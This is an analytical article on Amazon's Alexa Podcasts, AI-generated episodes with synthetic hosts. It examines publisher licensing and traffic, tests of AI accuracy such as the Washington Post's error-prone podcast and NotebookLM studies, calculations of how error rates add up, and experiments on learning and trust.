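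Amazon might not need a licence for a script that takes only the facts from an article, because copyright protects the article's wording rather than the facts it reports. Perplexity replied "You can't copyright facts" when CNN sued it in May 2026.

Condé Nast, Forbes, Business Insider, Politico and Vox Media, all Amazon partners, are among the publishers suing the AI company Cohere, in part over what they call "substitutional summaries" of their articles. According to Press Gazette, the publishers have won the first round.

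### The substitution argument

The phrase "substitutional summaries" points to the main worry about Alexa Podcasts, which The Next Web set out in its launch coverage. The argument has four premises:

1. The episode satisfies the listener's interest in the subject.
2. It offers no link to the publisher.
3. Without the episode, the listener would have visited the publisher's site or app.
4. The lost visit costs the publisher advertising money, or a subscription the visitor might have bought.

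Whether an episode satisfies the listener depends on the subject. The highlights of last night's game may be enough, but someone who has heard about the Colosseum still needs opening hours and ticket prices, and might be keener to read about it than before. The Next Web treats the listener's need as met but has no data on what listeners do next.

The claim about links is also uncertain. Condé Nast said in 2025 that Alexa+ could link to the source of a summary. The Times promised "direct links to Times products", according to TheWrap's *New York Times Strikes AI Licensing Deal With Amazon*. Both statements are about Amazon's assistant in general, so they do not establish that podcast episodes have links. Even if episodes had links on a screen, they would be of little use to someone who is driving.

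The third premise matters most, since a publisher loses nothing if the listener was never going to visit. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the web, where publishers have been losing visits. In a survey that Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported in February 2026, 54% of publishers said their traffic had fallen somewhat or significantly during 2025. The survey does not separate the effect of AI summaries from other causes, such as social media.

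Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, says in its lawsuit against Google that about 20% of the Google results that link to its sites include an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and places above the links. It also says that its income from shopping links has fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024 because Google sends it fewer visitors. These are the claims of a company seeking damages. Google replied that the summaries send traffic to a greater variety of sites.

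It can be hard to find out why a publisher has lost traffic. Press Gazette (2026) reports that Reach's page views rose 6% in the first half of 2025 and then fell 8%, mainly because of changes at Google. The big loss was in traffic from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, which fell by almost half. North did not know why. He called Reach's search traffic "relatively stable" despite AI Overviews, though Reach had never had as much of it to lose.

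Falling traffic can be expensive for publishers. Reach wrote down the value of its business by £222.8 million. AJ Bell's *Mirror publisher Reach swings to loss in 2025, cuts costs further* (2026) links the charge to lower expectations for digital revenue as referrals declined. Reach's digital revenue fell only 0.9% that year, so the charge mostly reflects revenue it expects to lose later.

Even a precise measurement of how AI summaries affect search traffic would be a poor guide to audio. A summary on Google may stop someone from clicking a link they were about to open, but someone who asks a speaker for a podcast while cooking probably had no plan to visit a newspaper's website. They might otherwise have played music, the radio or a podcast with human hosts. An executive at a large publisher told Digiday that Google's AI Mode and ChatGPT were more likely than Amazon's voice products to take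 significant traffic from the Times.

Publishers also have more freedom to refuse Amazon than to refuse Google, because turning down Alexa+ does not affect their place in Google's search results. Penske complains that it cannot keep its articles out of Google's summaries and still appear normally in search.

Audio could be worse for publishers than search in other ways. A search summary is usually about a paragraph long, which leaves plenty for the article to add, whereas a ten-minute episode could cover everything of interest in several articles. Generated episodes also compete with publishers' own recordings. Axios noted in 2024 that a handful of media companies supplied Alexa with flash briefings, short news bulletins presented by their own journalists. If a listener replaces one of those with a generated episode, the publisher loses an audience it already had on Alexa, and the loss won't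 appear in its website statistics.

### What publishers may gain

Amazon's defenders can point out that it pays publishers, while other AI companies have taken articles without permission. By June 2026, publishers had brought around a dozen cases against OpenAI and about six against Perplexity, according to Press Gazette. Digiday found no publisher lawsuits against Amazon in its review at the end of 2025. Even a small fee is an improvement for a publisher whose articles AI companies would otherwise scrape without paying.

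That does not make the fee fair. Publishers negotiate separately with what David Buttle, a publishing consultant, described to the Reuters Institute as "a handful of players with endless resources". A small paper that fears its rivals will sign anyway has little reason to hold out. Based on the views of eight publishers, Digiday gave Amazon six out of ten for willingness to pay, behind OpenAI at eight and Microsoft and Meta at seven.

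Episodes might also reach people who would never have read the articles. A listener might hear a magazine's reporting on drone photography, for example, without knowing that the magazine exists. The publisher then loses no visit, and under a contract like Reach's it earns a fee.

 Reach of this kind does little for a publisher's reputation unless the hosts name their source.

Local papers have the most obvious need for the money, since they have been losing advertising for years, but the sums could be small. If Amazon split $20 million a year among 200 papers, the low end of what it reportedly pays the Times alone, each would get an average of $100,000. This is only an illustration, and the real figure may be far lower. Payment by use might bring in even less, because most of the subjects Amazon suggests for episodes, such as sourdough and Machu Picchu, don't call for a local newspaper.

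An episode about a town's school budget might depend entirely on one paper's reporting, so the paper would have a strong claim to payment. It would also have the most to lose, because the episode would give listeners the reporting that people subscribe to the paper for.

### A break-even example

Some invented figures show how the fee and the losses compare. Suppose Amazon pays a newspaper one cent per use, and Alexa+ uses its articles 10,000 times a month. The newspaper earns $100. If a subscription costs $10 a month, the loss of ten subscribers cancels that income:

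10,000 × $0.01 = 10 × $10

The newspaper therefore breaks even for the month if one use in every 1,000 leads a subscriber to cancel. But it also loses what that subscriber would have paid in later months. If each one would otherwise have stayed for 20 months, each cancellation costs $200, and the monthly $100 makes up for only half a subscriber. The newspaper then breaks even at one cancellation per 20,000 uses.

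Lost visits matter much less in this example. Suppose a visit earns two cents from advertising and one use in ten replaces a visit. The newspaper loses 1,000 visits, worth $20, and still gains $80 after its fee. A free site that lives on advertising could therefore gain under terms that would hurt a newspaper with many subscribers.

The type of contract matters as use grows. At 50,000 uses a month and one lost subscriber per 1,000 uses, the newspaper loses 50 subscribers, or $500 in the first month. Payment by use would also rise to $500 and cover the loss, while a flat fee of $100 would leave the newspaper $400 short. New subscribers who discovered the paper through an episode would improve the result under either contract.

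### What Amazon gains

Amazon does not charge for individual episodes, so its return has to come from elsewhere. Prime includes Alexa+, which gives members a reason to keep subscribing. Podcasts are a small part of a membership that also includes deliveries and video, so their effect on retention is probably slight and would be hard to measure.

The feature also gives people a reason to use Amazon's devices, and Amazon has been adding the assistant to more of them. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) presented three tablets in October with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229.

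Advertising could bring in money more directly. PPC Land reported the day after launch that episodes carried no advertisements from outside brands, and Amazon's announcement mentioned no sponsorship. Both sources describe the product in May, so they don't show whether episodes carry advertising in December 2026.

Alexa+ itself already had advertising by then. In April 2026, Amazon added Sponsored Tiles to Alexa+ on Echo Show devices, so someone who asks what to watch may see a paid promotion for a video channel. PPC Land observed that Amazon has tended to launch Alexa+ features without advertising and add it later, and that advertisers already spend heavily on audio about travel, hobbies and careers.

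If Amazon sold advertising in episodes, a publisher on a flat fee might get nothing from advertisements in episodes that use its reporting, because none of the known terms of Amazon's news licences includes a share of advertising revenue. Perplexity's publisher programme does share advertising revenue, and the AI search company Prorata pays out half of its own. Amazon could also profit without advertising, since a listener who finishes an episode on homebrewing may well buy the equipment from Amazon.

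## What tests show about accuracy

Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published an audit of Alexa Podcasts in the six months since its launch. The available evidence consists of three sample clips that Amazon chose, some tests of Alexa+ and other assistants, and several tests of AI podcasts from other companies.

### Amazon's music clip

The clip about new music has drawn the sharpest criticism of the three. Techdirt's openly hostile *Amazon Gets Into The AI Podcast Slop Business* quotes several lines from it, some via Variety. A male synthetic host claims that more than 50% of music listening now comes from unsigned artists, and his co-host replies that "the monoculture is just gone". He calls the range of new releases "the healthiest the music ecosystem has ever been". She says "There's no gatekeeping anymore" and that the algorithm works for artists in a way it didn't five years ago.

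The clip's claim that unsigned artists receive 50% of Spotify's payouts looks wrong. Spotify has reported that independent artists and labels together receive about half of what it pays out, and many of those artists have contracts with labels outside the three major record groups. The script may have shortened "independent artists and labels" to "unsigned artists", which would be an ordinary error for an LLM condensing its sources.

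The line about gatekeeping is harder to assess because it is an opinion, and no person is expressing it. If a human presenter said it, listeners could consider whether she works for a record label or has been wrong about such things before, but they can't do that with a synthetic host. A source could at most show that a particular person believes it, such as a streaming executive or a singer who found an audience without a label, and an accurate script would then name that person. The line also conflicts somewhat with the praise for the algorithm, since software that decides which songs people hear is a kind of gatekeeper. The opinion suits Amazon, which runs a music streaming service, but an LLM could easily have picked up this cheerful tone from industry commentary without anyone at Amazon wanting it.

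Amazon said only that its partnerships with publications let Alexa+ deliver accurate news. Techdirt overstates this as a promise that journalists will play a central part in checking the episodes. The clip is an extract, and the full episode may name a source for the 50% figure. But Amazon chose the clip to advertise the product, so presumably someone there listened to it and left the figure in.

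### Tests of Alexa+ and other assistants

The best result for Amazon comes from February 2026, three months before Alexa+ could make podcasts. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested Alexa+, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They used 20 false claims that were spreading online, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. In three separate prompts per claim, they asked each assistant whether the claim was true, asked for details as if it were true, and asked for a script that presented it as fact. Alexa+ repeated the false claim in none of its 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Gemini Live in 14.

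Requesting a script is fairly close to what a podcast user does. ChatGPT and Gemini complied with such requests about half the time. Both made a radio-style segment about the children of Ukrainian oligarchs dying in a fire in the Swiss ski town of Crans-Montana, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims.

Alexa+ passed all 60 of NewsGuard's prompts, but its true failure rate may be above zero. An assistant that failed 5% of the time would pass 60 independent prompts about one time in twenty. These prompts were not independent, because they covered only 20 claims, and an assistant that recognises a hoax in one wording will probably recognise it in another. If each claim counts once, an assistant that failed about 14% of the time would have the same chance of a perfect score. NewsGuard also counted a refusal to answer as a pass, so Alexa+ could pass without identifying the claim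 as false, though it often explained why the claim was false.

NewsGuard's headline summary attributes Alexa+'s performance to its access to accurate news sources. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, gave the same explanation and listed publishers whose work informs Alexa+'s answers, including the New York Times. The audit can't confirm this because nobody tested Alexa+ without its news partners. Blachez and colleagues themselves write that the companies disclose too little to explain the differences.

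Known hoaxes are also an unusual kind of error, because a company can train a model to treat them with caution and fact-checkers' rebuttals are already available for retrieval. No fact-checker has rebutted the false statement that Vespasian opened the Colosseum, because nobody is campaigning to spread it.

Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes a different weakness in earlier versions of Alexa, which credited some false answers to fact-checking organisations such as VERA Files. Many of Full Fact's later tests produced no wrong answer, and Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant around LLMs. The case is still a useful warning about podcasts, because naming a newspaper makes a synthetic host's claim sound better supported even if the newspaper never made it.

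The largest test of how AI assistants handle news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity but not Alexa+. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published it in October 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information.

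Major accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, though people sometimes quote the 45% as if almost half were false. Even the 20% is weak evidence about Alexa Podcasts in late 2026, because the journalists tested consumer assistants from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. Alexa+ can also draw on licensed articles, which may help. The finding that sourcing failed more often than accuracy is more likely to still hold. An assistant can retrieve a correct fact and still credit it to the wrong publisher, and better general knowledge would not necessarily prevent that.

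### The Washington Post's podcast

The closest comparison with Alexa Podcasts is "Your Personal Podcast", which the Washington Post released in its app on 10 December 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, it chose roughly four top stories based on the user's reading and listening history, and two synthetic hosts discussed each for less than two minutes. Users could change the topics and hosts and choose a length between four and eight minutes. The Post's product team spent about six months on it and built a system to score episodes for factual accuracy, attribution, voice tone and how engaging they were.

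Bailey Kattleman, the Washington Post's head of product and design, described the paper's process to NPR (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts*). One LLM turned a Post story into a short script, a second LLM checked the script for accuracy, and synthetic voices read the final version. All the material came from the Post's journalism. Amazon has not said that it uses a second model to check its scripts.

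Washington Post staff found mistakes in the paper's AI-generated podcasts within two days. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, cites four people at the paper who said the podcasts mispronounced words, credited quotes to the wrong people and invented other quotes. Some episodes presented a quoted source's opinion as the paper's position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating for all of us".

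The Post knew about the problem before the launch. In *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product*, Tani (2025) described an internal review of three rounds of tests. Testers marked each script as publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

These percentages are not rates of factual error, because some of the failed scripts may have been accurate. The company told testers to fail a script when in doubt, since it wanted the fullest possible list of issues to examine. An accurate script could presumably also fail for inserting commentary. The published account doesn't give the number of scripts or the order of the results, so readers can't tell whether the results improved from round to round. It is also unclear whether the second LLM had already vetted the scripts that people tested. If it had, the result reflects much worse on automatic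 checking.

The share of episodes that would have passed also depends on what "script" means. Kattleman used the word for a single story. If the testers did the same and failures were independent, only about 1% of four-story episodes would have passed throughout, even at the lower failure rate (0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01). If a script was a whole episode, about a third would have passed at that rate.

The review was pessimistic. It concluded that more small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The testers' caution therefore does not fully explain the numbers. The product team still recommended a release, with a label warning of errors and a promise to keep working on them with the newsroom.

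A Post spokesperson defended this as the normal way to develop a digital product, in which a company first releases a beta version and launches it fully only if it succeeds. Real listeners do reveal problems that internal tests miss, and the app advised them to "verify information" against the original stories. But calling the product a beta doesn't prevent listeners from hearing invented quotes or help the people they are attributed to. The Post's union noted that the paper corrects errors in its stories and asked why the paper should support technology held to a lower standard.

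It is not clear what became of the product. In February 2026 the Post cut more than a third of its employees, and Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* describes its audio department as "all but eliminated". But the product team had developed the AI podcast, so cuts to the audio staff do not show that the Post withdrew it.

The Post had an easier task than Amazon in some ways. It used its own edited articles, covered each in under two minutes and employed people who could compare the scripts with the originals, whereas Alexa+ has to combine material from many sources. But Amazon launched five months later, with different models, and the Post's testers applied a newspaper's standard for publication. The Post's failure rate therefore can't be applied to Alexa Podcasts, though the same kinds of error probably occur there, because misplaced quotes and unattributed opinions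 come from turning reported text into conversation, which both products do.

### Podcasts made from articles and research papers

Researchers and journalists have tested NotebookLM's Audio Overviews more than any other AI podcasts, usually by comparing an episode with the one document it was made from. They need to distinguish whether a statement is faithful to the document from whether it is true.

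*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) describes a podcast that NotebookLM made from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's LLMs. The hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The remark is true but unfaithful to the source, because the paper predates ChatGPT and does not mention it. The 2026 study used several LLMs to generate podcast transcripts from 1,520 documents in five domains, and used human judges to check that its automatic method of scoring faithfulness was reliable. It also proposes a repair method, catch-n-repair, that works with any model.

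For a student who wants to know what a paper contains, any statement the paper doesn't support is a fault. But a person who asks Alexa+ about the history of LLMs would want ChatGPT included, even if the sources don't mention it. Faithfulness to sources still matters for Alexa Podcasts, because a statement without a source is supported only by the model's training, but a count of unfaithful statements would overstate the number of false ones.

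Most of the other studies are far smaller. Ian Flynn of the University of Pittsburgh and Sean Peters of Middlebury College made Audio Overviews from three papers about volcanism on Mars: a five-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review. Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* (2026) reports that they found the summaries engaging and the analogies "fairly accurate and creative". All three overviews contained errors, always at the end. In one, the hosts moved from the discovery of a volcanic feature to the presence of liquid water and the possibility of life on Mars, neither of which was a conclusion of the paper. Other errors were subtler, and Flynn and Peters thought nonexperts might miss them.

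Three episodes are too few to establish where errors usually fall, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Podcast hosts like to end with a topic's wider significance, and a paper on lava flows contains little about that, so the model has to supply it. The remark about ChatGPT was also of this type. If Alexa episodes follow the same pattern, the part on the Roman Republic might be accurate while the closing minutes on Rome's lessons for today have no source.

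Tests on news stories had mixed results. For Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, four journalists listened to NotebookLM podcasts made from their own articles.

- Gabriela Flores had written about two infrastructure projects in New York. The podcast concentrated on one of them, took the side of the protesters and described part of Queens as isolated, which she said was untrue. It also offered reasons for the mayor's choice that her article did not contain.
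- Miranda Dunlap's story was about flooding in a Texas neighbourhood. The hosts went off on a tangent about disaster insurance being a scam, added material on flood control and kept expressing shock.
- Emanuel Maiburg found that the hosts took about four minutes to reach the main point. They also ridiculed the church, which his article about the Vatican's cartoon mascot had not done.
- Jess Craig, an epidemiologist and health reporter, was largely impressed. The podcast covered the range of views in her article on vaccine decisions without pushing the listener towards any of them, and she liked a new comparison of the immune system to a sleepy security guard.

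According to a summary on the same page, reporters called the added details about flood insurance inaccurate. Dunlap complained only that she had not written those details and that they made her doubt whether parts of the podcast were true. The details were unfaithful to what she wrote, but nobody showed that they were false. Flores's objection about Queens is the clearer case of a factual error.

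Craig's good result matters because distorting her article could have done the most harm. But with only one podcast per journalist, the test can't show whether the model is more accurate about vaccines than about trains or whether she was lucky.

An episode can get every fact right and still distort its subject. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, analysed Audio Overviews made from different kinds of text and found that they follow a fixed template and present other cultures in American terms. An Alexa episode on Tokyo's cultural traditions could describe each festival accurately but explain them all as local versions of American holidays.

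Medical educators have also studied AI podcasts, but mostly by collecting opinions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators* used subjective ratings from three education specialists and three clinicians who teach. In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, pharmacy students appraised a podcast about a journal article after an assessed presentation, and their training helped them identify the podcast's shortcomings. Neither design produces an error rate. The pharmacy exercise suggests that people find more faults when they have been taught what to look for and told to look, but most people don't listen to podcasts that way.

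### How small error rates add up

Even a system that is right almost all the time will often make an episode with a mistake in it. If a ten-minute episode contains 40 checkable claims, or one every 15 seconds, and each has a 99% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About one episode in three would then contain at least one error. At 98% accuracy, 55% of episodes would. Longer episodes are more likely to contain an error. Thesislink's *AI Can Turn Research Papers into Podcasts* describes a 23-minute podcast that NotebookLM made at its default length from the writer's own thesis. At the same density of four claims a minute, that podcast would contain 92 claims.

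| Accuracy of each claim | 5 minutes (20 claims) | 10 minutes (40 claims) | 23 minutes (92 claims) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 67% free of error | 45% | 16% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 91% |

These are illustrations, since nobody has published the accuracy of individual claims in Alexa episodes. Even if 99% of claims were accurate, a person who listened to five ten-minute episodes a week would hear at least one error in about 87% of weeks.

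The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic, because errors tend to cluster. If Alexa+ retrieves an unreliable article or confuses two people with the same name, several claims will be wrong. If 100 episodes contain 4,000 claims and 40 are false, about 33 episodes will have at least one error when the errors fall at random. If the errors come in groups of five, they will affect no more than eight episodes, each with at least five errors. Overall accuracy is 99% in both cases, but clustering is better for most listeners and much worse for those who get one of the affected episodes.

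Accuracy will also differ between topics. If half of all episodes covered easy subjects and had no errors, and the other half covered difficult subjects and were 98% accurate, 72% of episodes would be error-free rather than 67%.

The calculation also counts a wrong release date for an album the same as a wrong temperature for fermenting beer. It doesn't include omissions, or opinions like the one about gatekeeping, which can't be true or false.

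### Why errors are hard to catch by ear

A reader who doubts a sentence can reread it and search for its exact words, but a listener has to notice the problem while the hosts keep talking, and may be driving or have wet hands. Unfamiliar names, such as a Roman general's, are especially hard to look up if you have only heard them.

Audio also lacks some of the marks that help readers judge a text, such as the date at the top of a newspaper article and the quotation marks that separate a senator's words from the reporter's. A quote and a loose paraphrase can sound identical, which makes invented and misattributed quotes like those at the Post especially hard to spot.

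Most of the people who found errors in these tests already knew the material. Flynn and Peters knew the science, and the journalists had written the stories. Ordinary listeners usually ask for an episode on a subject because they don't know much about it, so they are less likely to notice errors. They could check the sources afterwards, as Flynn and Peters recommend, but Dunlap found that going back through the original material took up most of the time the podcast was supposed to save.

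### What an audit of Alexa Podcasts would need

A useful audit would start with requests like those Amazon suggests, such as last night's game or sourdough, and add some local and medical subjects where mistakes could do more harm. Auditors should make each request several times, because an LLM's scripts for the same request can vary in quality. They should also record the date, since Amazon can change the model without notice.

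They would then transcribe the full episodes, split the transcripts into claims and have at least two people who know the subject review them separately. The reviewers should mark each claim as true, false or impossible to verify, and rate how much harm a false one could do. They should also note serious omissions and opinions attributed to no one, and check whether any sources the hosts name support the claims. Sampling only the opening minutes could miss errors like those Flynn and Peters found later in episodes.

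Faithfulness is harder for outsiders to measure. NotebookLM's testers had the source document, but people outside Amazon may not be able to find out which documents Alexa+ retrieved. An independent audit could therefore establish how often episodes are wrong, but not why. Amazon could solve this by giving auditors the retrieved documents along with the scripts.

Auditing 100 ten-minute episodes would be enough to distinguish a product that is usually right from one that fails as often as the Post's scripts did. Reviewers would check about 4,000 claims. If 1% were false, the margin of error would be roughly 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster. The estimated share of episodes without any error would be less precise, at about 67% give or take nine points.

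Auditors should run the same checks on some human-hosted podcasts about the same subjects. People also get dates wrong and repeat things they half remember, so the 67% would mean little without a figure for how often a human-made episode on the Colosseum goes ten minutes without a mistake.

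## What experiments show about learning and trust

Amazon calls Alexa's episodes "audio lessons", but no published experiment appears to have tested what people learn from them. The evidence comes from other AI-made podcasts, which researchers have been testing on students since 2024. Most of these retold a textbook chapter or a journal article, and someone checked several of the scripts first, so the experiments mainly show what people learn from accurate episodes.

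### PAIGE

*PAIGE* (Do, Bin Shafqat and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 180 college students in the United States. All four authors worked at Google and used its Gemini 1.5 Pro model to write the scripts, so the company had an interest in the result.

Each student studied one chapter on philosophy, psychology or American government. Some read it, some heard a general podcast with two synthetic hosts, and some heard a podcast adapted to their major, age, interests and preferred way of learning. In a psychology podcast for a K-pop fan, the hosts used concert tickets to explain rewards. Everyone spent about 11 minutes on the material, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The average scores, with 20 students in each group, were as follows.

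| Chapter | Textbook | General podcast | Personalised podcast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | 5.95 | 5.85 | 7.30 |
| Psychology | 4.80 | 4.75 | 5.70 |
| Government | 7.15 | 6.10 | 6.70 |

The general podcast never outperformed the textbook. The personalised podcast clearly outperformed both in philosophy, but its lead in psychology could be due to chance, and so could the textbook's lead in government.

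Do and colleagues conclude that the value of personalisation depends on the subject, and some government students found the references to their interests irrelevant or distracting. The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, though. It reports a probability below 1% that differences this large between subjects would arise by chance, but its test result (F = 2.27) corresponds to about 6%. It may be simpler to say that personalising the podcast helped by about one question in ten. Averaged over the three chapters, students scored 6.57 with the personalised podcast, 5.57 with the general one and 5.97 with the book.

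The time limit probably hurt the readers, though they still kept up with the listeners. Eleven minutes is enough to hear a whole podcast but not to read most textbook chapters carefully, and the questions covered every part of the chapter.

Students rated both podcasts as more appealing than the textbook (5.25 against 4.52 on a seven-point scale), but these ratings did not correlate with test scores. Enjoying an Alexa episode about Rome is therefore not a sign that the listener has learned much. Alexa users can presumably ask for examples from football or cooking, which might bring some of the benefit of personalisation. Amazon has not said whether Alexa+ adapts episodes using information it already has about a user.

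### Experiments since 2025

Academic and medical researchers ran most of the later studies, and their abstracts name no funder. In short comparisons of listening with reading, these researchers mostly found that neither worked better.

In *AI-Generated Interactive Podcast vs Traditional Reading for Journal Club Preparation* (2025), Hanson, Gabor and colleagues had 28 resident doctors prepare for one discussion by reading a paper and for another with a NotebookLM podcast and a written briefing. The doctors scored 4.2 out of 5 with the AI materials and 3.9 with the paper. The researchers call the podcast "non-inferior". That claim normally requires deciding in advance how much worse the podcast could be and still pass, but their abstract gives no such limit. With so few doctors, the podcast could be slightly worse than reading or almost a full point better. The doctors may also have learned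 some of the material from the briefing.

The undergraduate honours project *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension* (Johal, 2026) compared NotebookLM audio with text by ChatGPT and text by a human expert. Immediate comprehension did not differ significantly among the three. Average scores rose slightly on a second quiz about four hours later, which suggests that some of the new questions were easier.

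A draw is quite a good result for audio, because people sometimes understand less when they listen than when they read. In *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, people who read health information from WebMD answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for those who heard it. For plain-language summaries from the BMJ, a medical journal, readers scored 72% and listeners 69%. An AI podcast shortens and reorders its source, which may partly make up for listeners not being able to reread.

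Studies lasting weeks come closer to normal use. Nanda Jafarian of the University of Amsterdam ran a randomised trial in a first-year course that gave one group AI-assisted audio modules in addition to the weekly reading. Each module took about 15 minutes and ended with self-check questions. According to the university's *AI is not the solution for better grades* (2026), the modules did not directly improve grades. But students who received them spent 60% more time on the textbook, about 35 extra hours, and students who read more tended to get better grades.

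The journal article has a more optimistic title, *AI-assisted audio-learning improves academic achievement through motivation and reading engagement* (2025). The experiment doesn't fully support the word "through", because Jafarian assigned the audio at random but not the reading. Part of the link between reading and grades may therefore reflect keener students. An Alexa episode might also lead someone to read a book, but most Alexa listeners have no set textbook or exam.

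In *Ears for examinations*, Joshi, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave medical students at two Indian colleges six revision podcasts with synthetic voices. People prepared the scripts, and senior teachers checked them. The analysis covered 239 students. On a 60-question test, average scores rose by 3.6 points at one college and 6.8 at the other. A month later, they were still 2.3 and 2.8 points above the starting level, although the second figure could be due to chance.

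The study had no control group, and students answered the same 60 questions each time, so practice and ordinary study could explain much of the gain. Joshi and colleagues suggest that students at the second college forgot more because they listened intensively instead of spreading the episodes out. They also argue that the amount of listening explains the difference in gains between the colleges. The p-value of 0.485 in their text for the remaining difference supports this, but their table contradicts it by giving 0.005 for the same estimate.

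In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied an economics course at a British university, with 85 students in each of two years. In the second year, students received tutor-checked NotebookLM podcasts, FAQs and quizzes for half of the course. Their marks were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than the other half of the course would predict.

Most of that advantage came from a 1.61 fall in marks in the half without AI materials. Marks in the half with AI materials rose by only 0.73, which could be chance. Students may have moved revision time to the topics with podcasts, which would produce this pattern without any extra learning. The average is also sensitive to a few low scores, falling to 1.56 without the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year's second half.

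The result for weaker students is more robust. The share with marks below 60% fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the half with AI materials and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the other half. The materials also included quizzes and FAQs, so it is unclear how much the podcasts contributed.

Dang and Nguyen also discuss Rezvani's study of an American business course, where exam scores were about three points higher out of 15 in a semester with NotebookLM podcasts and study guides. The study compared one semester with another, so the increase could also have come from anything else that changed between them. The same simple comparison in the British course gives a difference of only 0.73 points out of 50.

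### Two hosts or one

None of these experiments compared a two-host conversation with a single narrator covering the same facts, so they can't show whether Amazon's choice of format helps people learn or makes them easier to persuade.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*, the plan for a trial with resident doctors, offers a theory for why AI-generated podcasts might help people learn. It likens the conversation between NotebookLM's hosts to two established teaching methods: elaborative interrogation, in which learners ask themselves why a fact is true, and explanation by a fellow student. But in a podcast, one host asks the question and the other answers it. If the benefit comes from working out an answer, the listener may get little of it.

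In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-guided Reflection on Learning Outcomes*, Menon, Cherney and colleagues (2025) gave 36 American undergraduates a 15-minute philosophy podcast with one synthetic host, whom the students could interrupt. For one group, the host also stopped after each section to ask for the most important thing they had learned, and continued only after an LLM had accepted the answer. This group scored 5.89 out of 10 and the other group 6.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that was asked questions also found the podcast significantly less appealing.

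Menon and colleagues used the same textbook as PAIGE's general philosophy podcast, but they covered one section and PAIGE covered a whole chapter, and the questions differed. The difference between their 6.50 with one host and PAIGE's 5.85 with two therefore doesn't show whether the number of hosts matters.

### The effect of the voice

A synthetic voice can affect listeners through its sound or through their knowledge that it is synthetic. Experiments can separate the two effects only if some listeners don't know the voice is synthetic. This is now easy to arrange because listeners often can't recognise synthetic speech. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites one study in which 529 listeners classified real and fake speech correctly 73% of the time, and another in which people recognised AI recordings only about 60% of the time. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 listeners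 tried to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech and were overconfident about their answers.

AI voices may be easier than human ones to understand in a noisy kitchen. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment with 80 young British adults in which cloned voices were up to 20% more intelligible than the human originals. However, Joshi and colleagues cite an established principle in research on educational media that people learn better from human voices than from machine ones. Their own students rated the AI voice 3.6 out of 5 for clarity, but one called it "quite robotic". The principle might be weaker for AI voices that sound human, but testing this would require an experiment that compares how well people recall the same script in both kinds of voice.

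Results on credibility are mixed. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated the credibility of the message at 5.64 in a fully synthetic video with synthetic narration and 6.18 in the original. The pictures could have caused this difference as easily as the voice. *Digital Lyrebirds* reports that voice clones increased trust, partly because the speaker seemed similar to the listener, and that the effect was stronger when the audio was clearer. A stock host on Alexa may not seem similar to the listener.

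### The effect of being told

People who order an Alexa episode know its hosts are synthetic, but someone who walks in halfway through may not. The most relevant experiments therefore keep the recording the same and vary what listeners know about it.

In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) tested 60 people, most of them under 30 and very familiar with AI, with a NotebookLM clip of about five and a half minutes. He told one group that AI had made the clip and let the other assume it was a human production. He reports that those who knew about the AI saw significantly less need to check the facts. They also tended to trust the hosts more, but that difference could be due to chance.

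His table may show the opposite. According to its note, 1 meant "fully agree" and 5 "fully disagree". The informed group averaged 2.00 on the need to check facts and the other group 2.57, so the informed listeners would have seen more need to check. The results for trust would also reverse. Either the note or the conclusion is wrong, and the experiment can't support either view until someone establishes which.

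The reversed reading would fit earlier research better. Hebbel-Seeger cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies by Schilke and Reimann, who concluded that disclosing AI use lowers trust. But he also cites work in which labeling a text changed who people thought had written it but didn't make it less persuasive. *Digital Lyrebirds* likewise found no evidence that disclosure weakened people's trust in voice clones. Listeners might say they distrust an AI host and still believe what it said.

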